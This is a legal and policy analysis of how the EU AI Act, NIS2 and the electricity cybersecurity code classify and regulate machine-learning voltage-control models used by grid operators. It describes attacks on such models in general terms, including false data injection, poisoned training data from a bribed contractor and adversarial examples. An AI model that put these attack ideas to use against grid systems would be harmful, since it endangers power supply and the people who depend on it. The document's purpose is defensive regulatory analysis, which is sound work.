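The exclusion of cybersecurity tools follows recital 55. The Commission's example is a tool that watches network traffic, alerts security staff and runs independently of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. If it fails, the grid keeps running, although intruders may go unnoticed. A learned detector of false data injection is harder to classify. It examines voltages and power flows to keep operators from getting a false picture of the grid. It is high-risk if this also counts as anomaly detection in support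 of grid stability, but not if it is purely cybersecurity.

### Can a warning tool cause a blackout?

One of the Commission's reasons for excluding the outage-warning tool is that a wrong warning creates no outage. This is true of false alarms, but a warning tool can also fail to give a warning when one is needed, and the Commission does not discuss that case for electricity.

An unnoticed alarm failure played a large part in the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Shortly after 2.14 p.m., a programming error stalled the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators got no warning that it had stopped. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and no alarm sounded. Neighbouring companies telephoned to ask about line trouble, but the operators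 trusted the alarm system to alert them and did not grasp how serious the situation was. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron as late as about 4.05 p.m. could have stopped it from spreading; but operators will not cut off their own customers if they do not know there is a problem.

The alarm software was ordinary code, and it did not cause the blackout alone. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the regional coordinator's state estimation was not working for much of the afternoon. The case still shows that a tool that only informs people can contribute to an outage, because they don't act when it fails to alert them.

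The Commission could answer that its excluded tool is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation, whereas FirstEnergy's operators depended on their alarms. That distinction is fair, but it makes the classification depend on operators' habits, which the provider cannot see and which change over time. Operators who have received accurate warnings for a year will probably check the other displays less often. A machine-learning tool can also fail less obviously than FirstEnergy's software did, because it can keep running and sound its alarm in most cases but miss the one case that an attacker has prepared.

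The Commission treats missed warnings differently for bridges than for the grid. One of its road traffic examples, a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, counts as high-risk because, if it fails, nobody may notice an approaching collapse in time. The bridge does not need the system, which the Commission compares to an emergency button. In the outage example, however, the Commission treats the grid's ability to do without the tool as a reason not to classify it as high-risk. The two examples can be reconciled if a safety component is something that infrastructure can run without but that is important for running safely. The final guidelines would be clearer if they applied this distinction and considered missed warnings in every sector.

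### Does a model that runs the grid escape?

If safety components are by definition unnecessary for the system to function, a model that runs the system might not count as a safety component. Version C sets the taps itself, so a provider could argue that it is part of the grid's normal control and not an addition that protects the grid. The provider could also call the model's purpose automation, which Article 6(1a) lists among the excluded aspects. On this reading, the case for regulating a model weakens as a TSO becomes more dependent on it.

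The argument has weak points. Version C as described here is not necessary for the grid to function, because the operator can switch it off and move the tap changers manually. It would become necessary only if the TSO removed the alternatives or lost the staff who know how to use them. Even then, the provider would be relying on a recital to counter an article. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for automation whenever a failure would endanger health and safety. The opening words of Article 6(1a) apply it to the whole regulation, so both provisions cover Annex III as well as products.

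The remaining question is whether a wrong tap movement "would endanger" anyone. The provider's best precedent is the imbalance forecast, because the Commission did not regard the path from a bad forecast to a supply failure as direct. But a forecast affects the grid only through the people and programs that use it, whereas version C acts on the grid directly. If a wrong tap movement hastens a voltage collapse, a region loses power, which affects hospitals, traffic and people who depend on medical devices at home. The traffic examples also suggest that version C is high-risk. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flows is not, partly because it does not trigger any changes. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) also lists triggering a safe stop and supervising other safety systems among the functions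 the draft recognises, so a version C that blocked tap changers to prevent a collapse would qualify by its purpose alone.

Splitting the model into separate systems would probably not avoid the high-risk classification either. According to Modulos, the draft assesses several AI systems as one if their combined output serves a high-risk purpose, and it mentions AI agents that work together. A vendor could still pair a learned voltage forecast with a hand-written rule that moves the taps, and argue that the forecast is harmless and the rule is not AI. The classification would again depend on the consequences of failure, because a wrong forecast would move the tap changer without anyone checking it.

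### From when the rules apply

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products or parts of products. The EU postponed both dates, the first from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standard on quality management had come out that month and the rest were still in development.

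Systems already in use stay outside the requirements unless their design changes significantly after the start date. The exemption applies to the type and model, so if the vendor lawfully installs one copy of the voltage model in November 2027, it can sell further copies in 2029 without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Some TSOs are state-owned, but that does not necessarily make them public authorities, and the amendment does not settle the point. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the amendment has replaced that date.

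It is unclear whether the TSO's quarterly retraining counts as a significant change in design. The code and purpose stay the same, which suggests that it does not, but the new weights can change the model's behaviour. If retraining does not count, a model still exempt in 2032 could behave quite differently from the one that first qualified. If it does count, a TSO that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to stop retraining, which would make the model fit the grid less well over time.

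### The result for the three versions

Assume that the TSO is a critical entity, and that the vendor first sells the model after 2 December 2027.

| Version | On the wording of the Act | Under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A, warns | Arguably high-risk, because it exists to prevent dangerous voltages | Probably not high-risk if it is one precaution among several |
| B, recommends | Arguably high-risk, for the same reason | Uncertain, but closer to high-risk than A |
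| C, acts | High-risk | High-risk, unless the provider shows that a failure endangers nobody |

Version A matches the included anomaly detector because it supports decisions on grid stability, but it also matches the excluded outage-warning tool. The full simulation and the protection relays stay in place, so the model is not essential to safety, at least on paper, which favours the exclusion. If the TSO dropped the simulation because the model had proved reliable, the case for the exclusion would mostly disappear.

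Version B cannot act by itself, and the Commission relied on that same feature for the outage-warning tool. But a wrong proposal can do harm that a false alarm cannot, because a hurried operator may accept it. The Commission gives no electricity example of a tool that recommends a switching action, and one would be a useful addition to the final text.

A TSO can also change a model's classification after buying it. If it buys version A as a warning tool and later connects it to the tap changers, it changes the model's intended purpose. According to the Commission's general chapter, a deployer who makes a system high-risk in this way can take on the provider's obligations. The TSO would then have to show that a model it did not build meets the requirements.

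## What does the AI Act require of a high-risk grid model?

The provider of a high-risk grid model, whether vendor or TSO, must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act before the model enters service and for as long as it is in use. These articles list the main attacks on learned models, but the provider decides how much resistance is enough and assesses its own compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left nearly all of this unchanged for infrastructure.

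### Testing against thresholds the provider chooses

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks a model poses in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the model before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so the vendor of the voltage model could, for example, promise that the model will miss fewer than one in a thousand of the cases where a voltage leaves its range.

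A model can meet such a threshold and still be easy to attack. The stability network that Song and colleagues attacked would have passed a test requiring 99 per cent accuracy under random noise.

Article 9 does not clearly require tests against an attacker. The best textual argument that it does is probably Article 9(6), which requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the neighbouring articles, including the one on tampering, but does not specify the kind of test. The Act's references to misuse give weaker support, because the Act defines misuse as a way of using the system, and an intruder who falsifies meter readings arguably does not use the model.

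### Data, logs and instructions

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for gaps in the data, such as an archive with very few outages. The data must suit the setting where the TSO will use the model, and under Article 42(1) a model trained and tested on data from that setting is presumed to meet this requirement. A vendor with several customers therefore has a legal reason to train on each TSO's own archive, in addition to the technical reason that models transfer poorly between grids.

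Article 10 does not mention tampering. False records are errors, but measurements that an attacker has designed to pass the residual check look genuine, so a provider could do its best to exclude errors and still train on them.

Article 12 requires the model to record events automatically, so that the provider and the TSO can monitor it and recognise risky situations. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for grid models. A vendor could log every alarm and tap command but not the state estimates behind them, and an investigator could not then replay the model's decisions.

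The provider and the TSO must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for this purpose, because ERCOT's hand-written rules can miss an input error for longer, and the TSO will have retrained the voltage model twice by then.

The instructions for use may help a careful buyer more. Under Article 13, they must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the model, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. A TSO can therefore ask what evidence supports the stated level of cybersecurity, and the answer should show whether the provider tested the model on altered inputs.

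### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the model to be designed so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable operators to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This matters most for version B, since an operator who accepts every proposal provides no real oversight. One operator may approve a tap change, because the Act requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification.

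Human oversight works poorly against false data injection. The operator's screen and the model draw on the same state estimate, so a false estimate makes the model's output look sensible. To catch the attack, the operator needs information from another source, such as a separate meter or a telephone call to the substation. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an independent source, although a provider could reasonably include one.

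### What Article 15 requires against tampering

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups as one way to achieve this. Its fifth paragraph covers resistance to attackers, which the Act classes as cybersecurity. Researchers often call both kinds of resistance robustness, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness.

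The fifth paragraph begins with a firm rule. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then requires technical solutions that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Finally, it lists AI-specific attacks against which the solutions must include measures "where appropriate":

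- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components that the developer uses in training;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data, and model flaws.

Confidentiality attacks may matter more for grids than they seem to, because an attacker who wants to inject false data must know the grid's current layout, and a model trained on operating data could leak part of it.

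Read generously, "where appropriate" lets the provider decide that its model needs no defence against, say, adversarial examples. A stricter reading lets it leave out only defences against attacks that cannot realistically happen to its model, so a vendor that uses no ready-made components would not need to guard against model poisoning. The strict reading fits the text better, because the opening rule has no such qualifier. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also omits the qualifier, although according to the page its summaries are not binding.

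Even on the strict reading, Article 15 sets no level of resistance, so it does not settle whether a model is resilient if it withstands changes of 1 per cent in its voltage readings but fails at 5 per cent. A vendor could also argue from the research that an attacker would need to alter about half the grid's voltage readings, so a costly defence is out of proportion to the risk. That argument is fair for a model fed mainly by the TSO's own meters, but weaker for one that depends on weather data from outside.

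False data injection fits the wording badly because the list covers inputs designed to make the model err, and in this attack the model predicts correctly from a false estimate. The attacker exploits a weakness in the EMS, which the voltage model's vendor may not have built. Under Recital 76, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers should take the underlying ICT infrastructure into account "as appropriate". A vendor could still plausibly claim to satisfy Article 15 and leave this attack to the TSO's network security.

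### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn such general duties into technical detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A cybersecurity standard could specify which attacks to try, how large the changes should be and how much the tester should know about the model.

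The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, partly because the standards are late. The European Union's amending regulation also cites the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The only standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, including its procedures for testing, handling data and controlling changes. It does not specify how much tampering a model must withstand.

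If the standards are not delivered, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give providers the same presumption of conformity. It must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The new start date does not depend on any of these documents, so the duties could begin before vendors have an official test method. Even a finished standard would probably leave some questions about grids unanswered if it has to cover both recruitment software and grid control rooms.

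Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity, under which the Act covers adversarial examples.

### A shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 42(3), which the July amendment added, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software products. The voltage model should fall under it, since the vendor sells the model as software that connects to other systems. A model that a TSO builds only for its own use probably does not.

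The provision became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). This shortcut therefore took effect 16 months before the duty it helps grid vendors meet.

Read alone, Article 42(3) seems to let a vendor satisfy the requirement for resistance to adversarial examples through ordinary product security. The Cyber Resilience Act requires measures such as protection against unauthorised access and a way to deliver security updates. A vendor could do all this well without checking how its model reacts to altered voltage readings.

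According to a recital in the amending regulation, the system benefits from the shortcut only to the extent that the vendor's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements of Article 15. The amendment is not supposed to change how the two laws interact. A declaration that covered access control and updates but not data poisoning and adversarial examples should therefore not count for those attacks.

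On this reading, the route, like Article 15(5), requires appropriate measures against adversarial inputs but no particular test. It may still weaken enforcement, because an authority that doubts the model's resistance to such inputs would have to investigate beyond the vendor's signed declaration and show that it does not cover them.

The vendor can use the shortcut for deliberate attacks but not for accuracy and robustness, which recital 77 keeps separate. The vendor must still show directly that its model copes with faulty meters and unfamiliar conditions. Requiring direct evidence for attacks instead would have made more sense, because attacks are harder to test for.

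### Lighter procedures for infrastructure

A provider shows that its system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. Under Article 43(2), the provider of an infrastructure system carries out this assessment itself, without a notified body (an approved outside assessor). It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and keeps the documentation for ten years.

Providers of systems on the Annex III list normally assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems can need a notified body, and their providers must use this outside assessor if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist. The provider of a grid model assesses its own system even without them, although nobody has yet made the requirements specific.

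There are reasonable arguments for self-assessment. Few outside assessors understand power systems, a TSO is an expert customer that can run its own trials, and authorities can demand the documentation and logs later. But a vendor has an interest in passing its own test, and authorities may inspect only after something has gone wrong.

The Commission may extend outside assessment to infrastructure, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It would probably have to add infrastructure to the list of specialisms for notified bodies first. The new list, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has codes for regulated products and biometrics but none for infrastructure.

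Providers must register most Annex III systems in a largely public EU database, but Article 49(5) requires them to register critical infrastructure systems in a national register instead. This may be meant to protect the grid, since a public list would show attackers which control rooms depend on which model, but it also prevents researchers and other TSOs from seeing which systems are in use.

A vendor that claims an Article 6(3) exception for version A, and so treats it as not high-risk, must register it in the EU database, because Article 49(2) makes no exception for infrastructure. Oddly, the tool that only warns would then be listed publicly, but the one that moves tap changers would not.

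Article 27(1) also exempts infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and private providers of public services must otherwise carry out before they use a high-risk system. The exemption probably matters little, because a voltage model is not used to make decisions about individuals. However, the assessment would have required the TSO to describe which groups a failure was likely to affect, such as people who rely on medical devices at home.

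### When a failure must be reported

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. For critical infrastructure, the definition covers only a "serious and irreversible disruption" of management or operation. The provider must report such a disruption within two days of the provider or the TSO becoming aware of it.

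The word "irreversible" excludes most blackouts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which still seems to be the only version, explains the term through cases where physical infrastructure must be rebuilt or specialised equipment that is not readily available must be replaced, such as a substation whose repair involves lead times of years. Power returned within about a day after the Iberian blackout of April 2025, so if a learned model had caused it, the disruption alone would probably not have met the definition.

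Other parts of the definition could still apply. Providers must also report deaths within 10 days, and serious harm to health or serious damage to property within 15 days. Indirect causes count. The draft's examples include a doctor who relies on an incorrect analysis and harms a patient, and an operator who follows a wrong proposal from version B seems comparable. A near miss does not count, because the definition requires actual harm.

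Article 73(9) may reduce the reporting duty further, because providers subject to equivalent duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reads the draft as applying this exemption to critical infrastructure under NIS2, which would leave all other incidents to the sector's own rules. But the exemption depends on the provider's own reporting duties, and NIS2 may cover the TSO without covering the vendor. The draft also describes incidents that are reported under NIS2 and are serious incidents under the AI Act, and it should explain more clearly how the two sets of rules fit together.

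### Version C under these rules

Each vendor chooses its own thresholds and assesses itself, so two vendors could sell version C with very different documentation. The thin answers below might not satisfy an authority, but nobody has to approve them before the sale.

| Requirement | A thin answer | A thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Few missed cases on ordinary archive data | The same, plus cases chosen to make the model fail |
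| Data (Article 10) | The TSO's archive and simulated outages | The same, with archive records checked against independent meters |
| Logs (Article 12) | Tap commands and alarms | Also the inputs and the version of the weights behind each command |
| Oversight (Article 14) | A stop button that freezes the tap changers | A stop procedure that depends on the state of the grid |
| Tampering (Article 15) | Access control and security updates | Also tests with altered readings, and a limit on tap steps that the model cannot change |

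Article 14 requires the stop button to halt the system "in a safe state", and which state is safe depends on the grid's condition. When voltage collapse threatens, freezing the tap changers is often right. If the voltage is rising, a frozen tap changer may leave equipment exposed to overvoltage. The vendor has to decide what should happen in each case and who takes over voltage control from the model.

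Version C also influences its own training data, because each tap movement changes the voltages that enter the archive used for the next retraining. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn in service to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. It is unclear whether retraining every three months counts as continuing to learn, but the problem exists either way.

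If it does count, Article 43(4) offers the vendor a way to avoid a new conformity assessment after each retraining. Changes that the vendor determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not a substantial modification. The vendor could specify, for instance, that the permitted range of tap steps never changes and that new weights enter service only after passing the original tests. These conditions would be useful, but if the tests include no altered inputs, a retrained model could meet both conditions and still be easier to attack than the original.

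Suppose that falsified readings lead version C to move several tap changers the wrong way, and a region loses power for six hours. If the fault destroys a large transformer that takes years to replace, the two-day deadline probably applies. If a patient dies because a ventilator at home stops, the provider has 10 days to report it. If power returns and nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, Article 73 probably requires no report, even though an attacker caused the blackout by manipulating a learned controller.

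If there is a report, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates and overwritten training data as warning signs. But this rule covers the provider's investigation, and the quarterly retraining is the TSO's routine work. The next retraining could replace the weights the model used when it moved the tap changers, unless someone saves a copy.

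## What do NIS2 and the EU electricity cybersecurity code ask of operators?

The AI Act leaves part of a grid model's protection to the TSO that runs it, since a vendor can argue that falsified measurements are a problem for the TSO's network security. NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), makes that security a legal duty of the TSO. The duty applies to any technology, so it covers the voltage model as well as office email. The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity adds procedures, but most of them are not yet binding.

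### A duty on the company

NIS2 divides companies in critical sectors into essential and important entities. A large TSO is essential, and so is any company its government has named a critical entity under the CER Directive, whatever its size. Authorities may inspect and audit essential entities without waiting for signs of a breach. Each member state must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

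A TSO cannot pass these duties to a supplier. They apply whether a company maintains its systems itself or outsources the work, according to a recital reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. Article 20 requires a company's management to approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. It also requires member states to make it possible to hold managers liable for infringements. Because managers approve the measures rather than each system, a TSO could turn version B into version C by connecting it to the tap changers without a board decision.

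Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures that take into account the state of the art, the cost, the company's exposure to risk and the severity of possible incidents. The EU has set detailed requirements only for certain digital sectors, such as cloud and data centre services. For other companies, each member state sets the precise measures above a common minimum, according to NCSC Ireland's *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance*. A vendor that sells the voltage model in several countries may therefore face different requirements in each.

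The directive's recitals mention AI as a means of defence. Recital 51, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, calls on member states to encourage AI that could improve the detection of cyberattacks. Recital 89 recommends that companies consider machine-learning systems to strengthen their own security. Neither recital covers attacks on those systems, and the AI Act excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity from its high-risk class. A TSO that installs a learned intrusion detector must therefore rely on the general wording of the directive's Article 21 to decide how well the detector should withstand manipulation.

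### Which measures reach a learned component?

Article 21(2) lists ten minimum measures. Some, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, protect the model only as they protect any software. Five others could require a TSO to examine the model itself, depending on how broadly the TSO or its supervisor reads them.

| Measure | Broad reading for the voltage model | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
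| Risk analysis | Lists data poisoning and adversarial examples as risks | Treats the model as one more program on a server |
| Supply chain security | Asks the vendor where its training data came from | Asks about the vendor's network security |
| Secure acquisition, development and maintenance, including vulnerability handling | Checks each retrained version before use | Installs updates for the server and its libraries |
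| Assessing whether measures work | Tests the model on deliberately altered readings | Audits firewalls and access rights |
| Access control and asset management | Protects the weights and the training archive against changes | Protects the running program |

The directive's definitions support the broad reading. A network and information system includes the digital data that its devices store and process for their operation, which should cover both the weights and the archive. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An input pattern that reliably makes the model miss a low voltage seems to fit, even if the code has no bug.

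Vulnerability handling, however, developed around software whose faulty lines a vendor can correct in an update, after which the customer can check that the fault has gone. A model has no faulty line to correct, and although the vendor can retrain it on the misleading pattern, the new weights may open a weakness elsewhere. Chung and Zhang's results suggest this risk, since their controller still failed against a stronger attack after being trained against a weak one. A TSO that takes this measure seriously would have to repeat its tests after each fix and each quarterly retraining.

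Supply chain security is probably the TSO's best legal tool for dealing with poisoned training data. Article 21(3) requires companies to consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier and the quality of its products, including its secure development procedures. Training is part of developing a model, so a TSO can reasonably ask who produced the simulated outages and who could have changed them. But the duty concerns direct suppliers, not the vendor's own contractors. According to the recital text that Springlex reproduces, companies "could consider" risks from other levels of the chain.

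It is unclear whether the state of the art already includes tests with altered readings. A supervisor could cite the attack methods and defences that researchers have published for years. A TSO could answer that the experiments ran in simulation, often under conditions that favoured the attacker, and that no accepted test method for grid models exists. Both positions are defensible, and Article 21 is vague enough that the answer can change as methods mature, without a new law. Until a supervisor or a court takes a position, a TSO that never tests its model this way has little reason to expect a penalty.

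ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published non-binding advice that could fill some of the gap. Its 2021 report on securing machine-learning algorithms covers data poisoning and adversarial examples, and its countermeasures include adding adversarial examples to the training data. A 2023 report examines the threats to a system that forecasts electricity demand. The agency's yearly review, ENISA's *NIS360* (2026), rates the cybersecurity maturity of whole sectors, so it doesn't show how well operators protect individual models.

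The Commission has proposed changes to the directive, but they concern paperwork and scope more than technical measures. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) marks the changes proposed in November 2025, chiefly a single entry point through which companies could file incident reports under several EU laws. In January 2026 the Commission proposed further amendments to clarify who is covered and to lighten the burden on smaller companies. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still dates the current version to December 2022, which suggests that neither proposal has become law.

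### How the electricity code works

The electricity code is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366*. As a regulation, it applies directly, without national legislation. It covers companies whose processes, if attacked, would cause high or critical disruption to cross-border electricity flows, and calls them high-impact and critical-impact entities. National authorities identify these companies by comparing each one's score on an impact index with EU-wide thresholds.

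ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Cybersecurity risk assessment methodologies* (2025), a proposal from the associations of transmission and distribution operators, sets out the underlying limits. In Germany a possible loss of 1,500 megawatts of load counts as high impact and 3,000 as critical, while in Malta the figures are 250 and 500. The proposal also sets voltage limits as a share of the nominal value. On a 400-kilovolt grid, an attack has high impact if it keeps the voltage above 420 kilovolts or at or below 360 for more than an hour, or above 440 or below 340 for more than 30 seconds. If the consequences reach a neighbouring transmission operator, the impact is critical. Wrong tap movements in a stressed grid could plausibly breach these limits.

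The thresholds come out of the first of several risk assessments, each of which feeds the next.

| Step | Who carries it out | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for the assessments | TSOs propose, national authorities approve | Proposal by 13 March 2025 |
| EU-wide assessment, which sets the thresholds | ENTSO-E with the EU DSO Entity | 9 months after approval of the methods |
| Notifying the high-impact and critical-impact entities | National authorities | 13 June 2028 at the latest |
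| Company assessment | Each notified company | 12 months after its notification |
| National assessment | National authorities | 21 months after notification |
| Regional assessment | ENTSO-E with the EU DSO Entity | 30 months after notification |
| Regional plan to reduce the risks | TSOs | 36 months after notification, and by 13 June 2031 |

A notified company draws a perimeter around the assets it needs for its high-impact or critical-impact processes. Minimum security controls apply inside the high-impact perimeter and advanced controls inside the critical-impact perimeter. Critical-impact entities must prove their compliance every three years, through an independent audit or a national scheme of inspections or peer reviews. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the vendor of a grid model assess its own compliance. However, auditors check only the listed controls, so they would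 examine a model's behaviour only if one of those controls concerned it.

The definition of an asset includes information and software, so weights and training data qualify. But an asset belongs in the perimeter only if it is necessary for the process. The TSO could argue that the learned model is not necessary, because the TSO still runs its full simulation every 15 minutes and could control voltage without the model. In practice the model would probably fall inside the perimeter anyway, because its server is in the control centre next to the EMS, and the company must manage the risks of all assets within the perimeter. If the TSO keeps the retraining archive on an office network, or the vendor keeps a copy, the data that determine the model's behaviour could be outside the perimeter while the model is inside.

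The code's minimum supply chain controls for buying equipment must include recommendations on secure development, security updates for the product's whole lifetime and the right to audit the supplier. Critical-impact entities must verify during procurement that products meet their security specifications, through an EU certification scheme or their own checks. A TSO could include a test with altered readings in those specifications. The rules also call for a supplier to trace how it applied the specifications from development to delivery. Because the TSO retrains the voltage model after delivery, it would have to keep that record for the retraining itself.

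The operators' associations have begun the non-binding procurement advice with substation gateways, which connect substations to the control room. The slides in *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)* (2025) describe a security profile for them. Starting there also makes sense for learned models, because readings pass through the gateways on their way to the state estimator. Secure gateways would make it harder to falsify a model's inputs, but would not help if the model had been trained on false data.

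### Do the threat list and controls cover manipulated models?

The associations' proposal lists 12 threats that companies and authorities must consider. The list does not explicitly include manipulated models or poisoned training data. The closest threats are weaknesses that a supplier deliberately builds into a product, data that an attacker changes in transit, and sabotage by employees.

The list looks like this because of where its threats come from. According to ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Supporting document for the methodologies for cybersecurity risk assessments* (2025), five come from the code itself and the other seven from an annex to a 2011 standard on information security risk. Chen, Tan and Deka published their early attacks on machine learning models for the grid seven years after that standard. The associations also left out the standard's category for disturbance by radiation,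 which includes electromagnetic interference, although an attacker can use interference to distort a sensor's readings. Such an attack might still count as a physical attack, which is on the list.

The list arguably doesn't need a separate entry for learned models, because it describes how attackers get in, and an attack on a model has to use one of those routes. Someone who alters voltage readings to create an adversarial example changes data in transit, and a contractor who poisons a training set builds a weakness into a product. But the list also affects how companies respond. A company that reads "manipulation of data in transit" will think of encryption, and is unlikely to ask how much falsified data its model could tolerate if the encryption failed.

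The proposed assessment methods cover only malicious acts, not accidents. The code therefore does not apply to a voltage model that fails in an unfamiliar grid condition, whereas NIS2 requires measures against all hazards.

The provisional controls have a similar origin to the threats. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Supporting document for the methodologies for the provisional list of standards* (2025) explains that the associations took them unchanged from an annex to ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management, because the electricity sector already uses it widely. None of the other standards they selected is specific to machine learning. The minimum set also excludes controls that smaller companies would find difficult.

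Both lists can grow. National authorities may consider further threats, and the associations may extend the threat list after the regional assessments. Those assessments would be ready in December 2030 if authorities used all the time the code allows. The binding controls could come sooner because the associations must base them on the EU-wide assessment. That assessment is the best opportunity to include learned models, and it would help if some TSOs described how they use such models.

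### How far the code had come by late 2026

The code entered into force in June 2024 and soon fell behind schedule. Member states had until 13 December 2024 to designate the authority responsible for it. Bryska (2025), of ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, reports in *First year of implementation of the Cybersecurity Network Code* that ten months later only 10 of 27 had notified one. The operators' associations finished submitting their assessment methods in September 2025, six months late. All the national authorities must then agree on the methods. Where a state has not designated an authority, its energy regulator fills in. Bryska reports that a shortage of resources, especially at these regulators, made agreement harder to organise.

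ENTSO-E planned to start the EU-wide assessment in July 2026. In late 2026 companies were still candidates for the code's duties. ACER changed its guidance on security statistics so that candidates can submit data before they are formally designated. The first collection window runs from January to March 2027. The statistics count attacks with significant operational impact, identified threats and exploited unpatched vulnerabilities. They do not count attacks on machine learning models separately, so they would not show a rise in such attacks.

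Until the binding controls are in place, companies must "strive to progressively apply" the provisional guidance. The associations expect this voluntary phase to last until about the middle of 2027, although the code gives authorities until June 2028 to notify the companies. A TSO that installs the voltage model today therefore has to comply with its country's implementation of NIS2, such as the German KRITIS rules, and can prepare for the code's binding controls.

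### A poisoned model and no break-in

Suppose the vendor of version B buys some of its simulated outages from a contractor. An attacker bribes one of the contractor's employees, who gives the wrong answer for the cases where two particular lines are both out of service. The vendor trains the model on these cases without noticing, and the model passes its tests because few test cases combine those two outages. Two months later one line is down for maintenance, a storm disconnects the other, and the model proposes two tap steps in the wrong direction. The operator accepts the proposal, and at no point has anyone broken into a network.

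Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that network and information systems provide. The definition requires neither a break-in nor an attacker. It is unclear whether the poisoning compromised the integrity of data. The TSO could argue that it did not, because the weights on its server are exactly the ones the vendor delivered. The stronger argument is that it did, because the contractor's records were false, and so were the weights the vendor derived from them. The ISO's information security vocabulary defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so data can lack integrity even if no one tampered with it on the TSO's server.

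Companies must report an incident only if it is significant, meaning that it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. A regional power loss clearly qualifies. The words "capable of causing" could also cover a poisoned model whose bad proposal the operator rejected. NIS2 is broader here than the AI Act, which requires a provider to report only after actual harm.

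The greatest obstacle is practical, because the reporting periods start when the TSO becomes aware of the significant incident, and one bad proposal looks like an ordinary model error. The TSO may retrain the model, see the error disappear or move, and never suspect an attack.

If the proposal causes an outage, the TSO must report it even without knowing why it happened. It sends an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report describing the likely root cause is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still under way by then, the TSO files a progress report and submits the final report within a month of finishing its response. To discover the poisoning in time, the TSO would need the contractor's training data, which it has probably never seen, so a contract that gives it access to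 the training records would help more than extra time.

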